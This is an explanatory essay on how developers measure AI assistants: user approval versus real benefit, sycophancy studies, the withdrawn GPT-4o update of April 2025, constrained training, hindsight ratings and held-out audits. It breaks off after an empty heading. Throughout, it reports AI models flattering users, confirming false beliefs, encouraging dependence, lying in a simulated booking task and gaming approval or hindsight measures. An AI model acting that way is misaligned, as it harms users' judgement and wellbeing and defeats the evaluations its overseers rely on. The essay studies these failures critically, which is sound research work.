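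The study also can't show what training on live approval does, because its three open models are small and none was trained on ratings from people using the product. Shapira and colleagues suspect that such ratings are worse than those of independent raters, because someone who writes a prompt containing a mistake usually believes the mistake and will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. They haven't tested this conjecture.

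Meta's live test with hearts and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggest that user ratings can noticeably change a model's behaviour, but neither compared users with independent raters. A direct test would train two copies of the same SFT model on the same prompts and replies, one with ratings from the people who wrote the prompts and the other with ratings from strangers. Both copies would have the same earlier training, so if the first agreed with more false beliefs, the difference would come from who gave the ratings.

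## Trading the measures off against each other

A developer who measures respect, approval, use and output must choose which model to release based on several numbers. The decision is easy when the same model scores best on all of them. But the reply that flattered the student would have got higher approval but a lower mark from the blind expert, and someone would have had to decide which measure mattered more.

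### Where the measures disagree

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found a conflict between what people approve of and what benefits them. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people recalled a real quarrel, such as one over leaving someone off a guest list, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and another to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. Both versions had to stay polite and empathic, so a difference in manners probably doesn't explain the results.

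| Rating after the conversation | Sycophantic chatbot compared with the critical one |
|---|---|
| I was in the right | +25% |
| I am willing to apologise or put things right | −10% |
| The replies were good | +9% |
| The chatbot is competent | +8% |
| The chatbot has integrity | +9% |
| I would use it again for similar questions | +13% |

A developer who saw only the last four rows would release the sycophantic version.

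In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit readers had blamed the poster. One poster had told his family about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had miscarried. A sycophantic reply made participants feel 43% to 62% more in the right and 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person, half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one. Participants thought more highly of a reply when told that a human had written it, but the flattery affected their judgement about equally whether the reply was labelled as human or AI.

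The experiments have two weaknesses. The researchers chose ambiguous quarrels for the live chats, so some participants probably had nothing to apologise for, and their reluctance did no harm. The critical chatbot was also harsh. People preferred being told that they were right to being told that they had behaved unacceptably, but this doesn't show that they would prefer flattery to balanced advice.

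#### 49% or 49 percentage points

The paper's most widely reported figure comes from a separate test of 11 models, which affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as "49 percent more likely than a human". Taken literally, that would mean the models affirmed users about 58% of the time on general advice questions, where people did so 39% of the time.

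The models' real rate on those questions was much higher. An earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the rate for each model, and these range from 77% to 94%, with an average of 87%. The gap between people's 39% and the models' 87% is 48 percentage points, which the *Science* version reports as "48% higher". In relative terms, the models affirmed users about 123% more often than people did. The overall 49% is very probably a gap in percentage points too, because it lies between the 48 points for advice questions and the 51 points for Reddit quarrels in which readers had blamed the poster.

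These rates also leave out the replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user had done, which were most of them. As a share of all replies, calculated from the preprint's counts, explicit endorsements made up about 25% for the models and 12% for people, while explicit objections made up 3% for the models and 19% for people. The models therefore differed from people more in how rarely they objected (about a sixth as often) than in how often they endorsed the user (about twice as often).

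#### How much flattery people want

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that users do not always prefer more flattery, so approval and benefit may not conflict at every level of it. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided with no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

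The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved people away from their first leaning by 0.22 standard deviations on average. On tasks with a correct answer, it also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Apparently even a biased adviser raised enough new points to shift people's views. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further toward their first leaning.

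The more sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their leanings less than the ordinary one did, but it didn't push them further toward those leanings than having no chatbot did. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

Both sets of results can be right because they cover different levels of flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with condemnation, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of flattery with a larger amount. Approval may therefore rise with some flattery and fall with more, and today's models may already be close to the level that gets the most approval.

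*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) fits this reading. Its participants discussed everyday topics with an ordinary AI, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one or an "objective" one. They rated the objective version lower than the other three on respect and satisfaction, and lower than the ordinary version on trust. The ordinary version did about as well as either sycophantic one. Participants felt less respected by the objective version, which is awkward for the view that honest disagreement shows people more respect. Engagement hardly reflected these differences, ranging from 3.3 to 3.6 exchanges per discussion across the four versions.

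An average can also hide differences in what people want. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, well above the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Releasing only the sycophantic AI would go against the choice of almost half the participants.

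#### Ratings and harm in real use

Laboratory conversations are short, and most participants are well. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might be losing touch with reality or with their own values. They looked for conversations that might distort the user's beliefs, and for ones where the user might hand moral judgements over to the AI or let it make personal decisions, for example by sending a partner the exact message it wrote.

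Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs of any of the three dangers had above-average thumbs-up rates. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up can't reflect that regret because users usually give it before the message has done any damage. Most of the people who took up a false belief expressed no regret, so asking them for another rating later might not have helped.

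These are correlations, and people who enjoy deferring to an AI may press thumbs-up more. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have a lasting wish to defer, and that a developer could decide to respect it. They also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, so combining several aims in one score hadn't removed the conflict.

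Engagement conflicts with benefit in a similar way. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a study in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. ChatGPT's humanlike voice made no difference to their wellbeing, but the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

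The study did not assign anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have led to the use instead of the other way round. Either way, the result is a problem for engagement metrics. Suppose one user in 100 sends 300 messages a day and the others send ten each. That one user sends 23% of all messages, so judged by message count she would look like the product's greatest success even if she were doing badly.

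### Predicting satisfaction from its parts

Designers of telephone systems faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. One system might complete more bookings while another took up less of the caller's time, and nobody knew how many minutes a completed booking was worth. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, took the answer from the callers. People use the system and fill in a satisfaction survey, and a regression finds the weights with which task success and the costs of the dialogue best predict their answers:

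$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,N(c_i)$$

Here κ measures task success, the *c*ᵢ are costs such as the number of turns, and α and the *w*ᵢ are the weights. The function *N* subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so that turns and errors are on the same scale. Success is the agreement between what the caller wanted and what the system recorded, corrected for lucky guesses:

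$$\kappa = \frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)}$$

If the two agree on 90% of details, *P*(*A*), and chance alone would produce 50%, *P*(*E*), then κ is 0.8.

Suppose a survey of callers gives weights of 0.4 for success, 0.2 for turns and 0.5 for corrections, meaning the times a caller had to put the system right. Two systems then compare as follows:

| | Average | Standard deviation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
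| Task success (κ) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Turns | 12 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Corrections | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

System A is one standard deviation above average on all three, so its performance is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.5, or −0.3. System B is half a standard deviation below average on success and a full standard deviation below on each cost, so its performance is −0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5, or 0.5. Callers would be happier with B, even though it gets more bookings wrong.

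This is better than guessing the weights, and it shows a designer what annoys people, but it treats satisfaction as the thing to maximise. If a researcher added the number of compliments to the formula and users liked compliments, the regression would give compliments a positive weight. A developer who wants to know when satisfaction misleads would have to replace it as the outcome with something else, such as the expert's mark for the student's revised plan, and find out which quick measures predict that.

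### Three rules and three winners

Once a developer distrusts approval as a final measure, it needs a rule for weighing approval against something else. Take three invented models, with approval out of 100 and the share of replies that are sycophantic:

| | Approval | Sycophantic replies, all conversations | Sycophantic replies, users in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 90 | 20% | 25% |
| Balanced | 82 | 8% | 15% |
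| Plain | 74 | 6% | 3% |

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, the method Meta used when it added predicted hearts to its helpfulness and safety rewards. If we subtract half a point of approval for each percentage point of sycophancy, Warm scores 90 − 10 = 80, Balanced scores 78 and Plain scores 71, so Warm ranks first.

A constraint sets a limit on a measure instead of giving it a weight. If the developer allows at most 10% sycophantic replies overall and wants the highest approval within that limit, the developer would reject Warm and choose Balanced.

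With finished models, the developer only has to cross out those above the limit. During training there is no list to cross out, so the developer needs a penalty that keeps the model within the limit as it changes. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to predict how helpful a reply was and another to predict how harmful it was. They then trained the language model for helpfulness while holding average harm below a limit. In simplified form, with *R* for the average reward, *C* for the average harm and *d* for the limit, training solves

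$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on harm. Training raises it while harm is above the limit and lowers it while harm is below. In the example, *R* is approval, *C* is the sycophancy rate and the limit *d* is 10. With λ at 0, Warm leads, but it exceeds the limit by 10 points, so λ rises. Warm still leads Balanced by 85 to 83 when λ is 0.5, but Balanced leads by 84 to 80 when λ reaches 1.

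The weighted sum chose Warm because its penalty, λ, was too low. With λ between about 0.67 and 4, it picks Balanced, and above 4 it picks Plain. With the constraint, the developer doesn't have to guess λ, although someone still has to choose the limit. If flattery earns approval, training is also likely to push the flattery rate close to that limit, for example to nearly 10% under a 10% limit.

Some models never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weight. If Balanced had an approval of 76 instead of 82, it would score higher than Warm only at a weight above 1.17 and higher than Plain only at a weight below 1. No weight meets both conditions, so a weighted sum would never select it. The constraint still would, because Balanced would have the highest approval of the models within the limit.

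The third rule is a gate, a set of tests that a finished model must pass regardless of its other scores. Suppose the developer allows at most 10% sycophantic replies overall and at most 5% in conversations with users in crisis. Balanced passes the first test but fails the second, so only Plain is left.

| Rule | Warm | Balanced | Plain | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 80 | 78 | 71 | Warm |
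| Constraint on the overall rate | Over the limit | 82 | 74 | Balanced |
| Gate with a crisis test | Fails both tests | Fails the crisis test | Passes | Plain |

Balanced loses here because the gate includes a test that the constraint lacked. A developer could add a second constraint for users in crisis. It is most important that somebody measures this group separately. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people. If all these users rated ChatGPT 1 out of 5 instead of 5, the average over all users would fall by less than 0.003.

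A model can easily pass a gate by luck if the test is small. If the crisis test consists of 20 conversations and allows one sycophantic reply, Balanced passes 18% of the time despite its true rate of 15%, and Plain fails 12% of the time. A team that submits a model like Balanced up to four times has a better than even chance of getting it through. Beating the threshold also earns no credit, so approval alone decides between models that pass.

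### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced this kind of decision with the GPT-4o update that it launched and withdrew in April 2025. It published two accounts of what happened, which are authoritative about its stated reasons, but in them the company is explaining its own mistake. New York Times reporters also investigated, interviewing more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously.

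#### What OpenAI reports

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen through simple addition. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point less than an honest one on the primary reward. If thumbs ratings add 0.6 points to the flattering reply, the honest reply still wins by 0.4. The honest reply also wins by 0.4 if a change to the model's memory alone adds 0.6. With both changes, the flattering reply wins by 0.2, and a team that tested each change separately would not have seen the problem.

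Before launch, the model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, so the company had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' impression. It went with the results, and later called this the wrong decision.

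The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to an earlier version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier and shorter account, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would catch flattery that people tire of. But it might miss the users Sharma and colleagues found still holding false beliefs that the AI had confirmed, because those users were satisfied.

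#### What the employees add

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI mentions patterns of use only as something its A/B tests track in general, so the claim about HH's return rates rests on the employees' account.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. According to the reporters, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees recalled a Slack channel the team had set up to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result. Either way, the company released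 the model because of the metrics, despite doubts among people whose job was to judge its manner.

The two accounts also differ in how firmly they identify the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI calls its own explanation an early assessment and says several changes may have contributed. Neither account includes a comparison with one change removed at a time, so that weighting may have caused most of the problem or only some of it.

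The rollback was a compromise. OpenAI judged HH too flattering and returned to a version from March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the reporters count GG among them. But GG was also better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI accepted its milder flattery to keep those gains.

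### After the rollback

OpenAI then changed its launch rules from something like a weighted judgement to a gate. It committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, based on a proxy measurement or testers' impressions, even when the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers. Under these rules, the testers' unease about HH could have stopped the launch. But OpenAI gives no thresholds in its accounts of the change, so the decision depends on someone's willingness to hold back a popular model because of an impression.

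GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking more. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test it. They found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and some felt that they had lost a friend. Others found it too agreeable. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. One user with health anxiety wrote that GPT-5 "agrees with everything" and gave them statistics on illness that made the anxiety worse. Many found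 the praise merely irritating, but people dealing with trauma or isolation often looked for affirmation and valued it. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing it altogether may be a mistake. The posts show why no single level of warmth would satisfy everyone, though not how common each view is, because people who post on Reddit are not typical users.

OpenAI responded by letting people choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly", so each user in effect sets the weight on warmth. This respects people's choices and suits users who want an answer without a compliment. But someone whom flattery harms may pick the same setting as someone whom it comforts. Conlon and Schwardmann's findings are somewhat reassuring, because their participants didn't seek out the chatbot for decisions where it pushed them further toward the option they already favored. Those decisions were about investments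 and gifts, though, while OpenAI worries about users in fragile states.

Commercial pressure also returned quickly. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This isn't evidence that OpenAI loosened its safety rules. A company can attract users with a faster or more accurate product, and a working gate would limit it to methods like these. But a growth target also rewards methods whose harms the gate doesn't measure, and harmful patterns over long conversations were a known gap.

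OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson said the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but return visits also include those of someone who comes back for hours every day because she can't stop. The OpenAI and MIT study is a reason to count users like her separately from those who return because ChatGPT is useful.

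By 2026 there was some evidence about how the wider industry was making this trade-off. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. They found no clear trend towards more sycophancy, and their deliberately sycophantic chatbot was far more sycophantic than anything on the market. Companies could make their models more flattering, but so far they have mostly held back.

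That test covers only the first reply, however. Sharma and colleagues found that in most of the Claude conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on. A model could therefore pass the test and still do harm later. Among conversations that users had rated, they also found that the share with moderate or severe warning signs grew between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They don't know why, but different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust the AI more.

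## Making measures harder to game

Users usually rate a reply before they have acted on it. The student, for example, pressed thumbs-up a month before she ended up with twenty interviews she couldn't use. A developer can ask for ratings later, keep some measures out of training, or look directly for the failure it suspects. These all make gaming harder, but not impossible.

### Rating a reply after its consequences

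*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests delayed ratings on a shopping chatbot. A customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three models or none. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating until a language model has simulated what happens after the purchase, when the customer may find that the television isn't 8K.

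The delay helps because a chatbot can change what a customer expects but not what she gets. Let *a* be her purchase, *s* the facts about the products and *U* her benefit. In simplified form, the two ratings reflect

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\left[U(s,a)\right] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}\left[U(s,a)\right]$$

where *b* is what the customer believes after the conversation and *w* is what the simulator believes. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot lies and leaves her 95% sure that the television is 8K, *V*_now is 0.9. A simulator that knows the specification gives −1. Even a poor simulator that thinks 8K has a 20% chance gives −0.6, and the chatbot can't talk it into a higher figure as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation.

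The training used no human feedback. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the chatbots, played the customer, ran the simulation and compared 10,000 pairs of conversations for each task. The researchers scored the outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet her requirement. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so if she paid $1,600 when a $1,000 television would have met her requirement, the score was 0.625.

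A chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached a simulated satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average outcome was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given with hindsight, the average outcome rose to 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the simulation used the chatbot's own small model.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of another chatbot. The participants chose which questions to ask, then read prepared answers.

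| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used only the first row would have shown almost no difference between the two versions. The first rating also correlated with the outcome for the hindsight version, but there was no significant correlation for the other version. Training on later ratings may make quick ratings more informative as well.

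This was an easy test, because each purchase had one requirement and a known answer. To judge the reply to the student, a simulator would have to recognise that twenty friends make a poor sample. If it missed this, as the student did, it would report that the study went well, and training would again reward the flattery. Withholding the conversation from the simulator prevents the assistant's replies from influencing its judgement, but does not correct mistakes it shares with the user.

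A chatbot could also game a measure based on hindsight by talking people out of buying anything, since someone who buys nothing never finds out that a product was wrong for them. The chatbot in the simulated booking experiments did something similar once a filter caught its lies.

Another way to game hindsight ratings is to delay bad consequences until after the simulated period. Liang and colleagues prove that the ratings come arbitrarily close to a full account of the consequences if the period is long enough, but the period needed can be long. If consequences count 10% less each day, events after day 10 can still shift a comparison by up to about three times the gap between the best and worst possible day, while events after day 50 can shift it by less than a twentieth of that gap.

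### Following up real users

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected delayed ratings of real conversations. Eight people installed a browser extension, BITE, that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations on topics such as homework, shopping and travel. When they later opened an email that resembled one of these conversations, such as a hotel confirmation after a chat about a trip, the extension asked them to rate that conversation again. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations and collected second ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours after the first.

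Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant felt completely sure of what ChatGPT had said about a workplace policy and repeated it to colleagues. The participant then learned that the policy no longer applied, which a rating given during the conversation could not have reflected.

The fall in trust was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), and none of the other four qualities changed significantly. With five independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 21% of the time. An email about hotels doesn't show that the person followed the chatbot's advice. The repeated questions may also have changed the answers, since one participant said the questions had made her warier of the chatbot's habit of affirming her. The study shows that delayed ratings are feasible and may differ from immediate ones, but it is too small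 to estimate the difference.

Two days is still a short time to judge advice about a career or a marriage. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking willing users again after days or weeks. Their answers would be used first to evaluate models and later, if they prove valid, to train them. For studies, the paper suggests two established questionnaires. The Satisfaction with Life Scale has five statements about one's life as a whole, each rated from 1 to 7. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The paper also suggests asking about the particular decision, such as whether the user regrets it.

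*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists other scales that a developer could repeat over time, including ones for loneliness, mental workload and dependence on chatbots.

People can follow an AI's advice without benefiting from it. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Anderson and colleagues note that the participants' well-being did not improve. A developer who measured success by whether people followed the advice would have missed this.

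#### Dropout, cost and credit

People who stop using a product rarely answer its surveys. Suppose an assistant helps 80 of 100 users and harms the other 20. If half of those it helped answer a follow-up survey, but only a tenth of those it harmed do, the company gets 40 satisfied answers and 2 unhappy ones. That is a 95% satisfaction rate, even though the assistant helped only 80% of users. A company can also raise its score by driving unhappy users away before the survey. The remedy is to choose the sample when people start using the product and keep trying to reach those who leave.

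General measures of well-being also need very large samples, because one product is a small part of most people's lives. If a new version raises life satisfaction by 0.02 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Paying each person the $40 base payment that BITE's participants received would cost over $3 million. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes only about 1,600 people per group, so a developer will usually learn more from a narrower question, such as whether the user regrets the decision they discussed.

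Even a large randomised experiment can attribute a difference in outcomes only to a version of the product. It doesn't show whether one user's outcome came from a particular conversation among the sixty she had that month or from something else, such as a new job. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) also notes that outcomes are hard to trace to particular model behaviour. It calls the reliance on short-term satisfaction "alignment myopia", and adds that diaries and panel studies scale poorly and usually produce findings after the developer has finished the model.

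Training requires more frequent measurements. Anderson and colleagues describe three options. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score single replies for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective. A developer could also train a model to predict the outcome from an unfinished conversation. The option that takes the most resources is to wait for real outcomes and favour the conversations that led to less regret.

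The first two options reward a predicted benefit, which brings back the original problem. A chatbot could learn to end every reply with "how might he see it?", whether or not the question made sense. Researchers can also estimate scores on psychological scales from what people write, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that someone who doesn't mention a problem may still have it. A companion chatbot rewarded for lowering estimated loneliness could improve its score by changing the subject whenever a user mentioned feeling lonely.

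Denton and colleagues cite recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, as a similar warning. Platforms moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value", but mostly measured it by retention and continued use, which compulsive scrolling also raises.

### Keeping the audit separate from training

An audit measure is used to check a model but not to train it. In OpenAI's GPT-4o update, thumbs ratings were part of both the training reward and the A/B test, so user approval was not measured separately from training. Developers usually avoid this with a held-out evaluation, a test that they keep out of the training data and the reward.

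A developer can use an audit to decide when to stop optimising. In the earlier flattery example, choosing from 100 replies instead of ten lowered the average true value of the chosen reply by 0.25. Experts could detect this fall by rating the chosen replies, but individual replies vary so much in value that they would have to rate about 400 at each setting for the fall to be twice its standard error. A team that checked only 30 could easily miss the fall and keep optimising past the point where true value peaks.

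Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, which makes an ensemble. A cautious rule is to use the lowest score any of them gives. Suppose three reward models, adjusted to the same scale, score three replies to the student:

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the sampling problem | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Long and confused | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
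| Flattering | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Model 1 alone would choose the confused reply. The ensemble avoids that mistake because only one model makes it. But the ensemble chooses the flattering reply, which all three models overrate because they were trained on ratings from people who liked flattery. Averaging also can't remove errors that the models share. If half of the variance in the models' errors is common to all of them, averaging ten models removes 45% of the total variance, and no number of models can remove more than half. To reduce the shared error, a developer needs different or better-informed raters.

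#### Why an audit wears out

An audit becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to choose between versions, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose half of all new versions have a serious fault, and the audit passes every sound version and one in five faulty ones. A version that passes on its first attempt then has a 17% chance of being faulty.

Now suppose the team reworks every version that fails and resubmits it until it passes. Each rework has a one-in-four chance of fixing the fault. Otherwise the version is still faulty and again has a one-in-five chance of passing. Once every version has passed, 25% of those released are faulty. The audit is as strict as before, but faulty versions have had more chances to pass it. That share rises further if the team learns what the audit looks for and fixes only that.

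Anderson and colleagues recommend rerunning the same evaluations after each major update, so that outsiders can see whether a model has become more agreeable. This helps with comparison, but each rerun also gives the developer another chance to choose the version that scores best on the test. A reasonable compromise is to keep one fixed set of evaluations for comparing versions and, for each launch, to write a new set that the team runs only once.

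### Looking for the failure itself

A developer who suspects that a model flatters users can count flattering replies instead of waiting for the effects of flattery. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes the most detailed example from a company. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept those from distinct users, about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these conversations, users asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or how to handle a partner.

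Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded these conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they accounted for the most sycophantic conversations. Relationships were the topic of 12% of guidance conversations, so by these figures they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

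The company looked for causes and found that users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But this explains little of the gap in sycophancy between topics, because six more conversations with pushback in every hundred, each with a nine-point higher risk, add only about half a percentage point. Claude's hearing only one side of a quarrel, which the company also mentions, may matter more.

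To train Claude, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships that included the kinds of pushback it had found, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

To test the new models, the company had them continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, treating the earlier replies as their own. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell for other topics. The company acknowledges that many things changed between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

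The numbers also depend on AI graders. Staff checked by hand only a small subset, drawn from conversations users had agreed to share. Because Claude models graded both the training replies and the conversations, a reply that fell into the graders' shared blind spot would be rewarded in training and then pass the check. For example, a model could learn to raise one mild objection before agreeing with everything.

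A low sycophancy rate isn't enough by itself, because a model that contradicts everyone would score zero. The developer also has to count how often the model objects to people who are right. And the grades cover only what Claude wrote. Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and proposes interviewing people afterwards.

### May a developer decide what is good for users?

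A developer who used these measures would sometimes release an assistant that people like less but seem better off with. One objection is that adults choose their own friends and advisers, including flattering ones, and that a technology company has no business overruling them. People also disagree about what a good life is. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) argues for AI that supports human flourishing, but it also warns that such systems could push users towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness.

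Supporters of well-being measures reply that people also have preferences about their preferences. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who enjoys smoking but despises the habit. The student liked the compliment, but she would surely say she wanted a study that worked, so an assistant that tells her about the sample serves an aim she already has.

This reply works well when people can recognise a bad result later, but less well when the assistant has changed the standards they judge by, as it may have done for the Claude users who expressed no regret about a false belief.

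Giving users control answers more of the objection. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode designed for long-term well-being. Users would also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish guidance that people have consented to from goals that someone else sets for them.

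Consent has limits here. Many people never change a default, and Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels can steer users even when every mode is optional. Someone may choose the most soothing mode during a crisis, when they are least able to judge it. The choice can also affect other people, such as a friend who doesn't get an apology because a chatbot told the user none was due.

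Training on approval also involves a value judgment, because it counts what users feel in the first few seconds and ignores what they think a month later. The paternalism objection is strong against a company that secretly trains an assistant to promote its own idea of a good life, but much weaker against one that measures what happens to users and tells them. If a developer finds that one mode leaves people lonelier, it can say so next to the button for that mode and still let adults use it.

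### Choosing metrics for two products

These remedies suggest a procedure for choosing metrics:

1. Describe the target as a change in the user's situation, and say when it should be visible.
2. For each candidate metric, list how the model, the team and the user could raise it without that change.
3. Train on quick signals that still track the target among replies already selected for high scores.
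4. Count the likeliest failure directly, along with the opposite failure, and do so separately for the users it would hurt most.
5. Keep one audit out of training, and decide before seeing the results which of them would stop a launch.
6. Follow up a random sample of users, including those who left.
7. Replace the audit after using it to choose between versions.

#### A research assistant

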